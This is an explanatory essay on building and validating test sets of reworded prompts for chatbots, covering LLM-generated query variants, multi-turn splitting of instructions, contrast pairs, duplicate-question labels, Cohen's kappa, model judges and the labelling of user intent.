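Paying hundreds of people to write queries is expensive, so *Can Generative LLMs Create Query Variants for Test Collections?* (Alaofi, Gallagher and colleagues, 2023) had GPT-3.5 write queries for the UQV100 backstories. The prompt described the task and included one backstory with the queries people had written for it. GPT-3.5 reproduced between 10% and 19% of the human queries, depending on the settings and on how strictly the researchers defined a match.

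The human queries were more varied. Across all the queries for a topic, the top ten results contained about 191 different documents for the human set and 94 to 105 for the GPT-3.5 sets. But the two kinds of query found many of the same *relevant* documents, with an overlap of up to 71.1% among the top 100 results. So the model's queries were a fairly good substitute for finding relevant documents, but a poorer one for studying how people's wording varies. People might still write the queries that didn't match the human set, since more workers would have produced more wordings.

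One way to get more variety is to tell the model whom to imitate. Alaofi, Ferro and colleagues (2025), in *Demographically-Inspired Query Variants Using an LLM*, gave GPT-4 a query and a profile, and asked for three queries with the same meaning that such a person might write. Six profiles described invented people, such as a retired nurse and a curious child, eight described groups, such as voice search users, and four described changes to the text, such as misspelling it. With 129 original queries, the 18 profiles produced 6,966 variants. GPT-4 also wrote some variants without a profile for comparison.

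The model is supposed to preserve the original query's meaning as it interprets it, but the instruction to sound like someone else makes this harder. Rewriting "What to do if antibiotics cause nausea" as Noah, the curious child, GPT-4 produced "How can I feel better if medicine for sickness makes me throw up?" A child might well say this, but it changes antibiotics to medicine in general and nausea to vomiting. A search system called ANCE scored 0.35 on the original and 0.10 on Noah's version. Some of that drop may come from ANCE handling a child's wording poorly, and some may come from it retrieving results that fit the changed meaning.

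The imitation may also be inaccurate. Alaofi and colleagues cite research in which Hungarian speakers preferred shorter queries when searching in English. When GPT-4 imitated a non-native speaker, it wrote "What should one do when antibiotics make feel sick", which is longer than the original. One example proves little, but a tester who wants to know how a chatbot treats non-native speakers should compare the imitations with text those speakers have written.

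A language model can also write queries using knowledge the searcher lacks. Someone who has forgotten Thailand's old name can't type "Siam", but a model given the backstory could easily put it in the query. *The "Curse of Knowledge" in LLM Query Simulation* (2026) examines this problem by checking whether the ideas in a model's query appear in the backstory or in the queries people wrote. The paper also cites a comparison in which model-written queries varied more in syntax than human ones but led to different evaluation results. It concluded that models were not yet a suitable replacement for human searchers.

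### Splitting a request over several messages

People often reveal what they want bit by bit. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) studied this in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* by splitting complete instructions into series of short messages. In one example, the user asks how long a boy called Jay will need to get 60 snowballs if he can make 20 an hour but two melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the user opens with "How long before Jay's ready for the snowball fight?" and then mentions Jay's sister, the rate, the target and the melting in separate messages.

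GPT-4o divided each instruction into pieces and reworded them so that each made sense alone. The first piece had to state the main request, and the others had to work in any order. The researchers then tested whether models could do the task when given all the pieces in one list. They discarded an instruction if its score fell below 80% of the original's, and reviewed the rest by hand. In the main experiment, a smaller model played the user and revealed at most one piece per message.

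Laban and colleagues ran more than 200,000 conversations with 15 models and 600 instructions, covering tasks such as programming, arithmetic and summarising documents. On average, scores were 39% lower when instructions were split across a conversation than when they were given complete. When models received the pieces in a single list, they kept 95.1% of their original score, so the rewording explains little of the drop. That figure is high partly because the researchers had already discarded the instructions whose scores fell most in list form, but this can't account for most of the difference between the list and the split conversation.

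Models mainly became less reliable. Laban and colleagues ran each task ten times and compared good runs (the 90th percentile) with bad ones (the 10th). Scores on good runs fell by 16%, while the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled. In a smaller experiment with two models, splitting an instruction into two messages was enough to cause the problem.

Newer models do somewhat better. Laban's team repeated the test on them and found that the average drop in accuracy had shrunk from 39% to 33%, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* (February 2026). Some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python programming. Training can help much more. In *Found in Conversation* (2026), a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, improved from 44.7% to 71.7% on split instructions after training that included examples of waiting until the user had given enough information.

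It is less clear that the split version has the same intent at every turn. Suppose the simulated user gives the facts about Jay in the order above. By the fourth message, the model has been told that he makes 20 snowballs an hour and wants 60, so the right answer is three hours. The fifth message adds that two melt every 15 minutes, or eight an hour, so Jay gains only 12 an hour and needs five hours. The user wanted the same thing all along, but "three hours" was a correct answer to the first four messages.

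If a prompt is all the text the model can see, each message creates a new prompt. The early prompts fit many intents that the complete instruction rules out. Only the last prompt contains all the requirements of the complete instruction, so only it can form a same-purpose pair with that instruction.

Even that pair isn't quite a fair comparison, because the last prompt also contains the model's own earlier replies. Laban and colleagues added a final message that repeated everything the user had said. GPT-4o then averaged 76.6 across four tasks, compared with 90.9 when it received the same information as a list with no conversation before it. The final message was complete in both cases, so the earlier conversation must have lowered the score, probably because the model kept relying on its premature answers.

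The drop in scores therefore measures how well models wait for information and correct themselves more than how they respond to different wordings. Splitting a task does no harm when each part can stand alone. Two models translated a document about as well when they received it two sentences per message as when they received it all at once.

Testers can record which turns are answerable. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) labels every turn "underspecified" until the user has revealed all the facts needed for an answer. Eight people checked the 504 generated conversations and found that some facts listed as necessary only confirmed what a reader would assume anyway, so a turn could be labeled underspecified when it was already answerable. The researchers repaired or removed the faulty conversations, which left 423.

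### Changing the purpose and keeping the words

A set also needs contrast pairs, because a chatbot that replies "Please follow the signs" to every prompt would pass any test with only same-purpose pairs.

The best way to write a contrast pair is to change a single element. Kunievsky and Evans change only what fills the blank in a question, such as "walking" to "swimming". If the two questions also differed in length or tone, a model might give different answers for those reasons, and the tester would wrongly attribute the difference to the change of purpose. Using every wording with every filling also keeps style from indicating a particular intent. The disadvantage is that if one wording drifts from its intended meaning, it spoils 12 prompts.

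The change has to affect what the user would accept. Some of the fillings in Kunievsky and Evans's set don't do this. One question is how likely a shipping container is to suffer various kinds of damage, and "corrosion" and "rusting" count as different intents. Another is how much fuel the logistics industry uses, and the fillings include both "jet fuel" and "aviation fuel". A model that reasonably gives nearly the same figure for both members of these pairs will look less sensitive to intent. A third question is how many meals a household prepares "using" something, and the fillings include "weekdays" and "winter", so it's hard to tell what the user wants.

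Contrasts can also be too easy. Alaofi and colleagues checked that their human annotators were paying attention by pairing "what foods should you stay away from if you have asthma" with a question about food for losing fat. Such a pair works well for catching people who click at random, but almost any model could tell the questions apart.

Kunievsky and Evans also suggest reversing a prompt's meaning with a negation, which changes very little of the wording. The answers still need checking, because one answer can serve both prompts. For example, a full timetable would satisfy both a user who asks "Which trains stop at Oxford?" and one who asks "Which trains don't stop at Oxford?"

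### A small worked set

Suppose a tester wants to see how a chatbot handles a kitchen question. The tester first writes down the exact intent: *to find out how long cooked rice stays safe to eat in a fridge*. The table shows five wordings of this intent, one of which has drifted from it, and three contrasts. All the prompts are invented.

| Prompt | How the tester got it | Scale of a good answer | Verdict |
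|---|---|---|---|
| How long does cooked rice keep in the fridge? | Original | Days | Same purpose |
| For how many days does cooked rice stay good in the refrigerator? | Translation and back | Days | Same purpose |
| There's rice in the fridge from last night's dinner. When do I have to bin it? | Backstory about leftovers | Days | Same purpose |
| "How long does rice keep?", then "It's cooked", then "It's in the fridge" | Splitting | Days, after the last message | Same purpose at the end |
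| What is the shelf life of rice? | Paraphrase by a model | Months or years | **Drifted** |
| How long does cooked rice keep in the freezer? | "Fridge" changed | Months | Contrast |
| How long does uncooked rice keep in the fridge? | "Cooked" changed | Months or years | Contrast |
| How long does cooked rice keep outside the fridge? | "In" changed | Hours | Contrast |

Each contrast differs from the original by one word out of nine. The backstory version shares only four words with the original: "rice", "in", "the" and "fridge". A program that matched prompts by counting shared words would therefore group the contrasts with the original and leave out the backstory version.

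The drifted wording leaves out both the cooking and the fridge, so most people would take it to be about a packet of dry rice. The drift is easy to miss because the wording sounds like a neat summary of the original. The split version leaves out the same details at first, but its later messages supply them.

If the tester keeps the drifted wording, a chatbot that answers every prompt well will answer "a few days" to four of the wordings and "years" to the drifted one. The tester will conclude that the chatbot is easily swayed by wording. Checking each prompt against the written intent should reveal the missing details, and "What is the shelf life of cooked rice in the fridge?" would restore them.

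## Judging whether two prompts share a purpose

The tester with the rice question had only eight prompts to compare with one written intent. Someone with thousands of reworded prompts needs a test that several raters, or a program, can apply consistently to every pair. The tester also has to choose a level of detail first, because two prompts can share a purpose at one level and differ at another.

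The main tests compare the prompts' embeddings, what each question logically asks, which answers would satisfy the users, or what the users were trying to do. They are listed roughly from loosest to strictest, although a pair can fail one test and pass the next. Several examples below come from a set of question pairs that the question-and-answer website Quora released in 2017.

### From similar text to shared purpose

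The cheapest test needs no rater. A program turns each prompt into an embedding, *a* or *b*, and computes the cosine similarity of the two:

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

The score is 1 when the two lists of numbers point in the same direction. If the score passes a fixed threshold, the program treats the prompts as equivalent. *ContextCache* (2025) describes how semantic caches use this test. A semantic cache stores a chatbot's answers and reuses one when a new question is close enough to an old one, which avoids running the model again.

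*Semantic Caches for LLM Web Services Leave Their Error Budget Unspent* (Cui, Ma and Tang, 2026) includes some pairs from web search logs. "Best workout plan for weight loss" and "best workout routine to lose weight" have a similarity score of 0.89, and a human reviewer agreed that one answer suits both. A threshold of 0.85 would correctly match this pair. The fixed thresholds the paper tests, from 0.97 to 0.99, would all miss it, and they still let through wrong matches. According to the test data's labels, about 5% of all queries got a wrong answer in the worst run at 0.97, and about 2.6% did in the worst run at 0.99.

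*Similarity Is Not Validity* (2026) explains that very similar queries can need different answers because one constraint or instruction differs, so the scores of good and bad matches overlap. Raising the similarity threshold therefore discards true paraphrases without removing all the false matches.

The simplest embeddings just add up the vectors for the separate words, so "Which trains go from Leeds to York?" and "Which trains go from York to Leeds?" have a similarity of exactly 1, even though the users want different trains. Newer embeddings take account of word order, but changing one word in a long prompt may still barely affect the score.

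We can distinguish the two train questions by checking whether each entails the other. One statement entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. Questions aren't true or false, but we can say that one question entails another when every complete, true answer to the first also answers the second. A list of trains from Leeds to York doesn't answer the question about trains from York to Leeds, or vice versa, so neither question entails the other. Sharma, Graesser and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Language Understanding with the Quora Question Pairs Dataset*, liken finding duplicate questions to checking that each one entails the other.

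This test is too literal for many ordinary requests. One Quora pair consists of "Is there any difference between Pepsi and Coca-Cola?" and a question about what the difference is. "Yes" completely answers the first question but not the second, so the pair fails the test. But someone who asks the first question almost certainly wants to know what the difference is. The merchants in Clark's telephone experiments made the same assumption when they volunteered their closing times.

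The satisfaction test gets the Pepsi pair right, because a description of how the drinks differ would satisfy both people. *Improve Quora Question Pair Dataset for Question Similarity Task* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2021) uses a common version of this test, in which two questions are equivalent if they "can be adequately answered by the exact same answers".

That wording could lead a rater to match prompts that have different purposes. Another Quora pair asks how to get a McDonald's franchise and how to get one from INOX, an Indian cinema chain. "Apply through the company's website" is a passable answer to both, so a rater who looks for one shared answer will match them. But a good account of McDonald's fees is useless to someone who wants to open a cinema. The rater must instead ask whether *every* good answer to one prompt would be a good answer to the other. Raters can't list every good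 answer, but they can try to write one that would satisfy only one of the two users.

Even with this stricter version, a rater can't tell the late traveller from the pursuer. A direct question about purpose ("What was each person trying to bring about?") makes this possible, but only if the rater knows who each person is. Otherwise, the rater has to invent a backstory, and two raters who understand the words the same way may invent different ones.

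The question can also lead raters to overlook what the users asked for. In one Quora pair, one person asks "Is universal health care good?" and the other asks whether the United States should introduce it. Evidence from Europe might fully answer the first question but only partly answer the second. Labeling the pair as same-purpose would therefore be a mistake in a test of robustness to wording, although a rater could reasonably say that both people want to make up their minds about health policy.

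How strict to be depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. In a cache, as *MemBoost* (2026) points out, a false match can give a user a wrong answer, while a missed match only means generating the answer again. Likewise, in a robustness test, a false match makes a good model look inconsistent, while a missed match only leaves the tester with one fewer pair. It therefore makes sense to use embeddings to find candidate pairs and the satisfaction test to decide which to keep.

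### What Quora counted as a duplicate

Quora's collection is the best-known large-scale attempt to label duplicate questions. Its rule came from how Quora wanted its website to work. In its announcement, reproduced in Baselight's *First Quora Dataset Release*, the company calls for a "single question page for each logically distinct question". For example, "Which state in the United States has the most people?" and a question about the most populous state in the USA should share a page because their intent is identical.

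The rule mixes two tests that can give different results. The Pepsi questions, which Quora labels "not duplicate", are logically distinct but probably have the same intent.

Sharma and colleagues counted 404,290 labelled pairs, of which 149,263, or 37%, were duplicates. Quora's first sample consisted mostly of duplicates, so the company added non-duplicate pairs, including some "related questions" on similar topics. The 37% therefore doesn't measure how often Quora's users repeat one another.

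Quora also used the data for a competition on Kaggle, a website for machine learning contests. The competition's description, copied in *Quora Question Pair Analysis* on GitHub, says that human experts labelled the pairs, but warns that the labels are "inherently subjective" and that "reasonable people will disagree". It describes the labels as a reasonable consensus overall that may be wrong about individual pairs. In 2023, *Contextualizing the Limits of Model & Evaluation Dataset Curation* found no detailed account from Quora of how the labelling worked.

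The table shows some labels that are hard to reconcile. The Bangalore pair comes from the software company Explosion, the franchise and desert pairs from Le and colleagues, the bird pair from Sharma and colleagues, and the others from a copy of the data on Hugging Face, a website that hosts datasets.

| One question asks | The other asks | Quora's label |
|---|---|---|
| For the best digital marketing school in Bangalore | For the best one in Pune | Not duplicate |
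| How to get a McDonald's franchise | How to get an INOX franchise | Duplicate |
| How the Sahara's temperatures compare with the Gobi's | How they compare with those of the Dasht-e Kavir, a desert in Iran | Duplicate |
| For the best places to visit in Dublin | For free places to visit there | Not duplicate |
| How a condo and a townhouse differ | How they differ and what they have in common | Duplicate |
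| "What bird is this?" | "What is this bird?" | Not duplicate |

The bird label looks like a simple mistake that more raters would probably have corrected. The others suggest that the labels do not follow one rule about which details matter. Changing the city makes two questions different, but changing the company or the desert does not. Asking for free places counts as a new question, but adding a request for similarities doesn't. Extra raters would not fix this unless they all knew which details to count.

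A program can also do well on these labels without understanding much. Sharma and colleagues tried several neural networks, and the most accurate, at 83.4%, represented each question as the sum of its word vectors. The networks that processed the words in order reached 81.4% to 82.3%. Always answering "not duplicate" would score 63.1%. Summing the vectors discards word order, so the most accurate network can't tell the Leeds and York questions apart. A good score on the Quora pairs is therefore weak evidence that a program would detect drift.

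Le and colleagues tried to find the mistakes in Quora's labels. They trained a language model called BERT on most of the labelled pairs and wrote a separate rule that compared the names of people, places and organisations in each pair. In the remaining 40,000 or so pairs, they found 182 that Quora had labelled as duplicates but that both BERT and the rule treated as different. They mixed these with 90 pairs that Quora, BERT and the rule had all labelled as duplicates, and asked five people to label all of them without seeing the earlier labels. By majority vote, the five judged that 150 of the 182 were not duplicates.

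Le and colleagues picked the 182 pairs because they looked suspicious, so the 82% error rate doesn't apply to Quora's duplicates as a whole. The 150 overturned labels are only about 1% of the duplicates in that part of the data. The true number of wrong labels is probably higher, since the search would have missed any mistake that BERT had learned from Quora's labels. The desert pair is one of those mistakes, because BERT also classified it as a duplicate.

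### Why 89% agreement can give a kappa of 0.16

Kunievsky and Evans had two people independently judge whether each of 200 paraphrases kept the intent of the original prompt.

| | Rater 2: same | Rater 2: different | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rater 1: same** | 175 | 15 | 190 |
| **Rater 1: different** | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| **Total** | 182 | 18 | 200 |

Rater 1 accepted 95% of the 200 paraphrases and rater 2 accepted 91%. They agreed on 178, or 89%. Two people who both say "same" nearly every time will usually agree even if neither reads the prompts, so this agreement rate is weak evidence that their judgments are reliable.

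Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement, $p_o$, with the agreement that chance would produce, $p_e$, if each rater kept the same overall rate of "same" but handed out the answers at random:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here both raters would say "same" by chance 0.95 × 0.91 = 0.8645 of the time, and both would say "different" 0.05 × 0.09 = 0.0045 of the time. Adding these gives $p_e$ = 0.869, so

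$$\kappa = \frac{0.89 - 0.869}{1 - 0.869} = \frac{0.021}{0.131} \approx 0.16$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Kunievsky and Evans call their kappa "mechanically low". They argue that raters extremely rarely gave "different" verdicts, which is known to depress kappa, and that the raters disagreed mainly about minor shifts of style or emphasis.

They are right that the imbalance matters. Chance alone would produce 87% agreement, so the raters have only 13 percentage points in which to show agreement beyond chance. A few verdicts can also change kappa a lot. If rater 1 had rejected three more of the paraphrases that rater 2 rejected, kappa would have been about 0.34.

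But the imbalance alone does not explain the kappa of 0.16, because the raters also disagreed about which paraphrases had drifted. Of the 25 paraphrases that at least one rater rejected, both rejected only three. If every paraphrase that rater 1 rejected had been among the 18 that rater 2 rejected, the totals in the table would be the same, but kappa would be about 0.69. Kunievsky and Evans also had people check 200 of the numbers that a program had extracted from models' answers. Those raters accepted 94% and 91%, which is almost the same imbalance, but kappa was 0.50.

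The more serious problem is that the sample contained so few changed intents. A third rater who marked all 200 pairs "same" without reading them would agree with rater 1 on 95% of pairs and with rater 2 on 91%, more often than the real raters agreed with each other. Kappa would be 0 in both cases, showing that this agreement was no better than chance, but it wouldn't show how many drifted prompts the real raters had missed.

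The acceptance rates can't show this either. A rater who accepted 95% of the 200 paraphrases could have caught all ten that had drifted, or only ten of 20. The human check is decent evidence that most of the paraphrases look faithful to people, but very weak evidence that people would catch the ones that aren't.

### Planting pairs that should fail

To find out whether raters catch drift, a tester can plant contrast pairs among the paraphrases without telling the raters which they are. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Kunievsky and Evans had added 200 contrast pairs. Both raters call 170 of them different, each alone catches a few more, and both miss eight:

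| | Both "different" | Only rater 1 "different" | Only rater 2 "different" | Both "same" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 real paraphrases | 3 | 7 | 15 | 175 |
| 200 planted contrasts | 170 | 12 | 10 | 8 |
| All 400 | 173 | 19 | 25 | 183 |

The raters still agree on 89% of the pairs, but chance agreement falls to about 50% and kappa rises to 0.78. The verdicts on the real paraphrases haven't changed. A tester should therefore report the mix of pairs along with kappa, and the results for the real paraphrases separately.

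The catch rate is the more useful result. Rater 1 caught 182 of the 200 contrasts, or 91%, and rater 2 caught 180. Only 4% got past both raters, so if the tester keeps a paraphrase only when both accept it, about 4% of drifted paraphrases like these would get through.

The test also needs enough planted pairs, because a perfect score on only a few is weak evidence that the rater is reliable. If a rater catches all *n* pairs, the tester can be 95% confident that the true miss rate for such pairs is below $1 - 0.05^{1/n}$. That limit is 26% for ten pairs and 3% for 100.

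The planted pairs also have to resemble the drift that the tester is worried about. Raters who can tell a question about asthma from one about fat loss may still miss that "What is the shelf life of rice?" no longer says the rice is cooked and kept in the fridge. Testers can find harder contrasts by looking for questions with very similar wording that aren't duplicates, as *Introducing TrGLUE and SentiTurca* (2025) did when building a Turkish counterpart to the Quora pairs. Some of the questions found this way will be true duplicates, so someone has to check them before planting them. Deleting one condition from a prompt is safer, because the tester knows exactly what changed.

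### Language models as judges

A language model can judge thousands of pairs cheaply, but it needs a definition of "the same." Kunievsky and Evans asked GPT-4.1 to answer yes or no to the question "Do these two sentences convey the same meaning and intent?" They didn't specify who might be asking or which differences matter. Since their prompts all call for a number, a more precise question would have been whether the same number, in the same unit, would be a good answer to both.

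Sotic and Kamps (2025), in *University of Amsterdam at the CLEF 2025 Eloquent Track*, show how readily a judge given a general instruction can accept rewrites as equivalent. They rewrote 15 prompts by hand in nine styles, including polite, aggressive and jargon-heavy. GPT-4.1 then scored each rewrite from 0 (completely different in meaning) to 5 (exactly the same intent). The average for each style ranged from 4.28 for jargon to 5 for aggressive prompts.

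Some of the styles change the request, though. The "System 1" rewrites averaged 4.94, but they encourage a fast, intuitive response. Someone who wants that would accept a one-line answer that might disappoint the person who sent the original. When Sotic and Kamps compared GPT-4.1's responses to the rewrites with its responses to the originals, the System 1 responses averaged only 3.11 out of 5 for similarity. Part of that gap may exist because the model followed the changed instructions.

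A better instruction fixes the context, the grain and the details that count. Maiti and Chowdhury offer a useful starting point for the last of these. In *Probing Instruction Execution Stability of Large Language Models under Semantic Paraphrase*, they require a paraphrase to keep the same objective, the same output format and constraints, and the same requirements on meaning. An instruction for the airport chatbot might read:

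> Two travellers each send one of these prompts to an airport's chatbot. Write down what each traveller is asking for, including any conditions, but not why they want it. Places, times, amounts, negations and any requested format or length count as conditions, but tone, politeness and spelling do not. Then try to write an answer that would satisfy one traveller but not the other. If you can, reply "different" and name the condition that differs. If you can't, reply "same". If that depends on something neither prompt reveals, reply "cannot tell".

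Writing out the two requests makes it harder for the judge to pass a pair just because the sentences look alike. The tester can also read these requests when a verdict seems odd.

To check such a judge against people, a tester needs to sample both its "same" and its "different" verdicts. Kunievsky and Evans's raters saw paraphrases that were meant to have passed the filter, so their ratings show how often people agree when GPT-4.1 labels a pair "same", but not how often it wrongly rejects a good paraphrase. Le and colleagues checked "different" verdicts by asking people about pairs that BERT and the naming rule both treated as different.

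About four fifths of the label changes Le and colleagues made were of a kind that no one had checked. In two tenths of the training data, BERT and the naming rule both judged 852 of Quora's duplicate pairs to be different, and people upheld about 83% of those verdicts. That count suggests roughly 4,300 such pairs in the whole training set. But the final procedure changed 22,460 training labels, because it also adopted BERT's verdict wherever the naming rule found no conflict.

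The choice of judge can make a large difference. When Cui and colleagues replaced one judge, Qwen3-8B, with the larger Qwen3.8-27B, the new judge accepted fewer matches, and the two caches they were comparing reused only 44% to 62% as many answers. This doesn't show which judge was right. On search queries, though, human reviewers were stricter than the labels that came with the data. Two of those reviewers reached a kappa of 0.957 on the queries they both judged. They were answering a concrete question, whether a stored answer was right for a new query, which may be easier to agree on than whether two sentences have the same intent. They may also have had a more even mix of good and bad matches.

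A judge is least useful when it misses the same errors as the model that wrote the paraphrases, as GPT-4.1 may when it checks its own translations. Suppose 10% of a model's paraphrases have drifted from the original purpose, and the judge accepts every faithful one. An independent judge that misses a fifth of the drifted paraphrases would leave a set with about 2% drift. If the model judges its own paraphrases and misses four fifths of the drifted ones, the set would have about 8% drift. Using a different model as the judge reduces this risk, though two models trained on similar text may still misread a prompt in the same way.

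Using the model under test as the judge can also cause problems. Sotic and Kamps used GPT-4.1 to judge the prompts, answer them and compare the answers, and they warn that this could bias the scores. If a model misreads a faithful rewording as a new request, it may also reject the pair when acting as judge, and a tester who then drops the pair loses a case the test was meant to find.

### A protocol for rating pairs

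The following procedure suits a test of robustness to wording, where the purpose is the exact request. For other uses, the tester should change the grain in step 1 and the question in step 4.

1. **Write down the standard.** State the intent in one sentence, describe who is likely to be asking and where, and list the details that count. For the rice question, these are that the rice is cooked, that it is in a fridge, and that the user wants to know how long it stays safe.
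2. **Plant contrast pairs.** Add at least 100, made by removing or changing one detail that counts. Include about as many contrasts as real paraphrases, so that "same" isn't a safe guess.
3. **Hide the answers.** Shuffle the pairs and the order of the prompts within each pair. Don't tell raters which prompt is the original, which pairs are planted or what a model decided.
4. **Have at least two people rate each pair alone.** Each rater writes down what both users want and then looks for an answer that would satisfy only one of them. "About two years" might satisfy someone who asks for the shelf life of rice, but it could make someone with leftovers ill, so that pair is "different".
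5. **Allow "cannot tell".** Raters should use it when the verdict depends on a fact that neither prompt contains, such as whether flight 718 leaves from Terminal B. The tester can then add the fact to both prompts or drop the pair.
6. **Keep only pairs that every rater calls "same".** Read the reasons for split verdicts before discarding them. If several raters split over the same detail, the standard is unclear, so rewrite it and start again with fresh pairs.
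7. **Publish the full table of verdicts.** Give the agreement rate and kappa for the real paraphrases and the planted pairs separately, along with the share of contrasts that each rater caught and the share that all of them missed.
8. **Test any model judge on the same pairs.** Use a model that neither wrote the paraphrases nor is under test, and give it the same standard. Compare its "same" and "different" verdicts with the people's before letting it rate the rest, and have people check a new sample whenever the prompts or the judge change.

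## Obtaining intent labels and why true ones are scarce

A tester who writes contrast pairs knows that the prompts in each pair differ, but nobody has that advantage with prompts from a chatbot's logs. An intent label is a recorded statement or category of what the user wanted. It is correct only if it matches what the user did want, which the logs don't record.

An intent label can come from an outside annotator, the user or a language model. An annotator has the text of the prompt, some guidelines and a general knowledge of people, but doesn't know who wrote the prompt or what was going on at the time. The user knows the context, but may have forgotten the goal, may prefer not to state it, or may never have had a clear one. A model has roughly the same evidence as an annotator and works much faster, so it can repeat one mistake across very many prompts before anyone notices. Users are the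 hardest to reach, and researchers mostly rely on annotators and models.

### What annotators can tell from a difficult prompt

Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026), in *Paved with True Intents*, had people write down the intents behind prompts that are hard to judge. Their dataset, AIMS, is for training classifiers to detect harmful prompts. They selected prompts from WildGuardMix, an existing collection of safety prompts, that a group of three small classifiers gave a 35% to 65% chance of being harmful. About 70% of these have the label "adversarial" in WildGuardMix, which usually means that a story or a role disguises the request.

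Six university students labelled the prompts. They saw only the prompt, wrote one sentence on what the user was trying to obtain, and rated the harm on a four-point scale from "completely safe" to "completely harmful". They spent a median of 57 seconds on each prompt. The guidelines told them not to guess at motives that the text doesn't support, so their sentences describe the request more than any further purpose.

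The finished dataset has 1,724 annotations of 1,275 prompts. Ferrao and colleagues removed another 222 annotations, mostly because the annotator had flagged the prompt as nonsensical, repeated or too ambiguous to label. The agreement figures therefore leave out some of the prompts whose purpose was least clear.

More than one student labelled 225 of the prompts. When Ferrao and colleagues reduced the four-point scale to "safe" or "harmful", the students' agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.55. The students' labels matched WildGuardMix's original labels on only 72% of prompts. About 15% of the prompts changed from safe to harmful, and 12% from harmful to safe.

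The kappa of 0.55 measures agreement about harm, though, and people can agree about an intent while disagreeing about whether it is harmful. One test prompt asks whether the chatbot is allowed to give instructions about illegal activities. A classifier trained on AIMS described the intent as "Ask about instructions for illegal activities" and labeled it harmful. Another version of the classifier gave almost the same description but labeled it safe. Two people can also both mark a prompt as harmful but disagree about what the user wants.

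For the intent sentences, Ferrao and colleagues report only the average embedding similarity, which is 0.62 between people and 0.50 between people and a small language model. The 0.62 is hard to interpret without the similarity between sentences about unrelated prompts. Two descriptions can also be very similar but differ in the one detail that matters, as with the train questions from Leeds to York and York to Leeds.

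Ferrao and colleagues provide better evidence by checking a model judge against two people. They used Gemma-3-27B to decide whether a machine-written description of an intent misrepresented the user's goal, with a student's sentence as the reference. On 100 of these comparisons, its verdicts matched a domain expert's 74% of the time and another human rater's 66% of the time. The two people agreed with each other on 80% (kappa 0.60). When the raters also had to separate good matches from decent ones, agreement between the two people fell to 66%.

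Two careful readers disagreed about one comparison in five, even when they had a reference sentence. The reference can also be wrong. In one prompt, someone claiming to be a civil engineer asks how to "eradicate a massive, antique infrastructure". The student called it harmful, but every model in the comparison described it as a request for a demolition guide and called it safe. Ferrao and colleagues admit that the models' reading is not obviously incorrect, and only whoever wrote the prompt could say which reading is right.

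The labels did help with training. Ferrao and colleagues scored the classifiers by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a classifier catches most harmful prompts without flagging many safe ones. A model trained on WildGuardMix's own labels averaged 0.800. Using the students' harm labels for the same prompts raised the average to 0.811, and adding their intent sentences raised it to 0.822.

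In a separate experiment, a model was trained with reinforcement learning to state the intent and then judge the harm. It scored 0.818 when rewarded only for the harm verdict, and 0.836 when also rewarded for matching the student's intent sentence. GPT-5.4, without this training, scored 0.815. Training a model to avoid mistaken descriptions of intent worked less well. Two versions of this method averaged 0.795 and 0.786 over ten runs, compared with 0.792 before training.

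Better results from a safety classifier don't prove that the intent sentences are true, because the tests compare its verdicts with other labels of harm, not with what users wanted. Writing out an intent could improve those verdicts simply by making the model restate a disguised request plainly.

### Agreement about the words and about the person

Annotators agree much more when the answer is in the text. To check the labels in VagueBench, which tests whether models ask clarifying questions, Zhang and colleagues had two graduate students and a language model each list the intents and details in 50 complete queries. For example, a query might ask for a summary in five bullet points, and the annotators didn't have to infer why the user wanted five. The students' lists had a kappa of 0.87 with each other, and 0.83 and 0.81 with the model's.

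These queries were unusually clear, since Zhang and colleagues had kept only about 5% of the original 100,000. The reported kappas also seem inconsistent with the description of the method, which says the pool consisted of every item that at least one of the three had listed. If two of them left an item out of such a pool, the third must have listed it alone, which counts as a disagreement between the third and each of the others. At least one of the three kappas must therefore be 0.5 or lower. A caption instead mentions a set of candidate items. If that set included items nobody listed, the figures are possible, but it is easy to agree on leaving out an implausible item.

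Sorting prompts into categories takes more judgement. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected more than 229,000 prompts that software developers had sent to coding agents. They wanted to classify each prompt by its purpose, such as creating code, fixing a bug or understanding existing code. Two annotators agreed on 68 of 90 prompts (kappa 0.71), then discussed their disagreements and settled on 100 reference labels. Qwen3.5-27B, the best model tested, matched 76 of these.

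If that rate held for the whole collection, about 55,000 of the model's labels would differ from what the annotators would have settled on. The model also saw each prompt without the conversation around it, and a message like "yes, do that" has no recognisable purpose on its own. This may partly explain why 31.5% of the prompts ended up in "other".

Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) studied about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot chatbot and had GPT-4o-mini label the purpose of each conversation. Their instructions came from an earlier project in which GPT-4 and a consensus of human annotators had reached a kappa of 0.57 on intent. Two people also judged whether users had completed their main task by the end of a conversation, and they agreed on 62% of the sample, with a kappa of just 0.25. To make this judgment, an annotator needs to know what would have satisfied the user, which users seldom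 say.

| What two people had to judge | Study | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which intents and details a complete query states | Zhang and colleagues | Not given | 0.87 |
| What kind of coding help a prompt asks for | Baumann and colleagues | 76% | 0.71 |
| Whether a description misrepresents a user's goal | Ferrao and colleagues | 80% | 0.60 |
| Whether a borderline prompt is harmful | Ferrao and colleagues | Not given | 0.55 |
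| Whether the user completed the main task | Hicke and Tomlinson | 62% | 0.25 |

Kappas from different tasks aren't strictly comparable, because they depend on the number of categories and how evenly cases fall into them. Ferrao and colleagues also deliberately chose difficult prompts. Still, the order is what we would expect if annotators are good at reading requests and much worse at guessing about the people who made them.

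### Why models can agree and be wrong

One response to disagreement is to write better rules. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (Berlin and Swanda, 2026) introduces a long rule document for each category of harmful conversation. The harassment document is over 300 lines long. Each document defines intent as an attempt to cause or obtain harm and includes rulings on borderline cases such as fiction or criticism of politicians.

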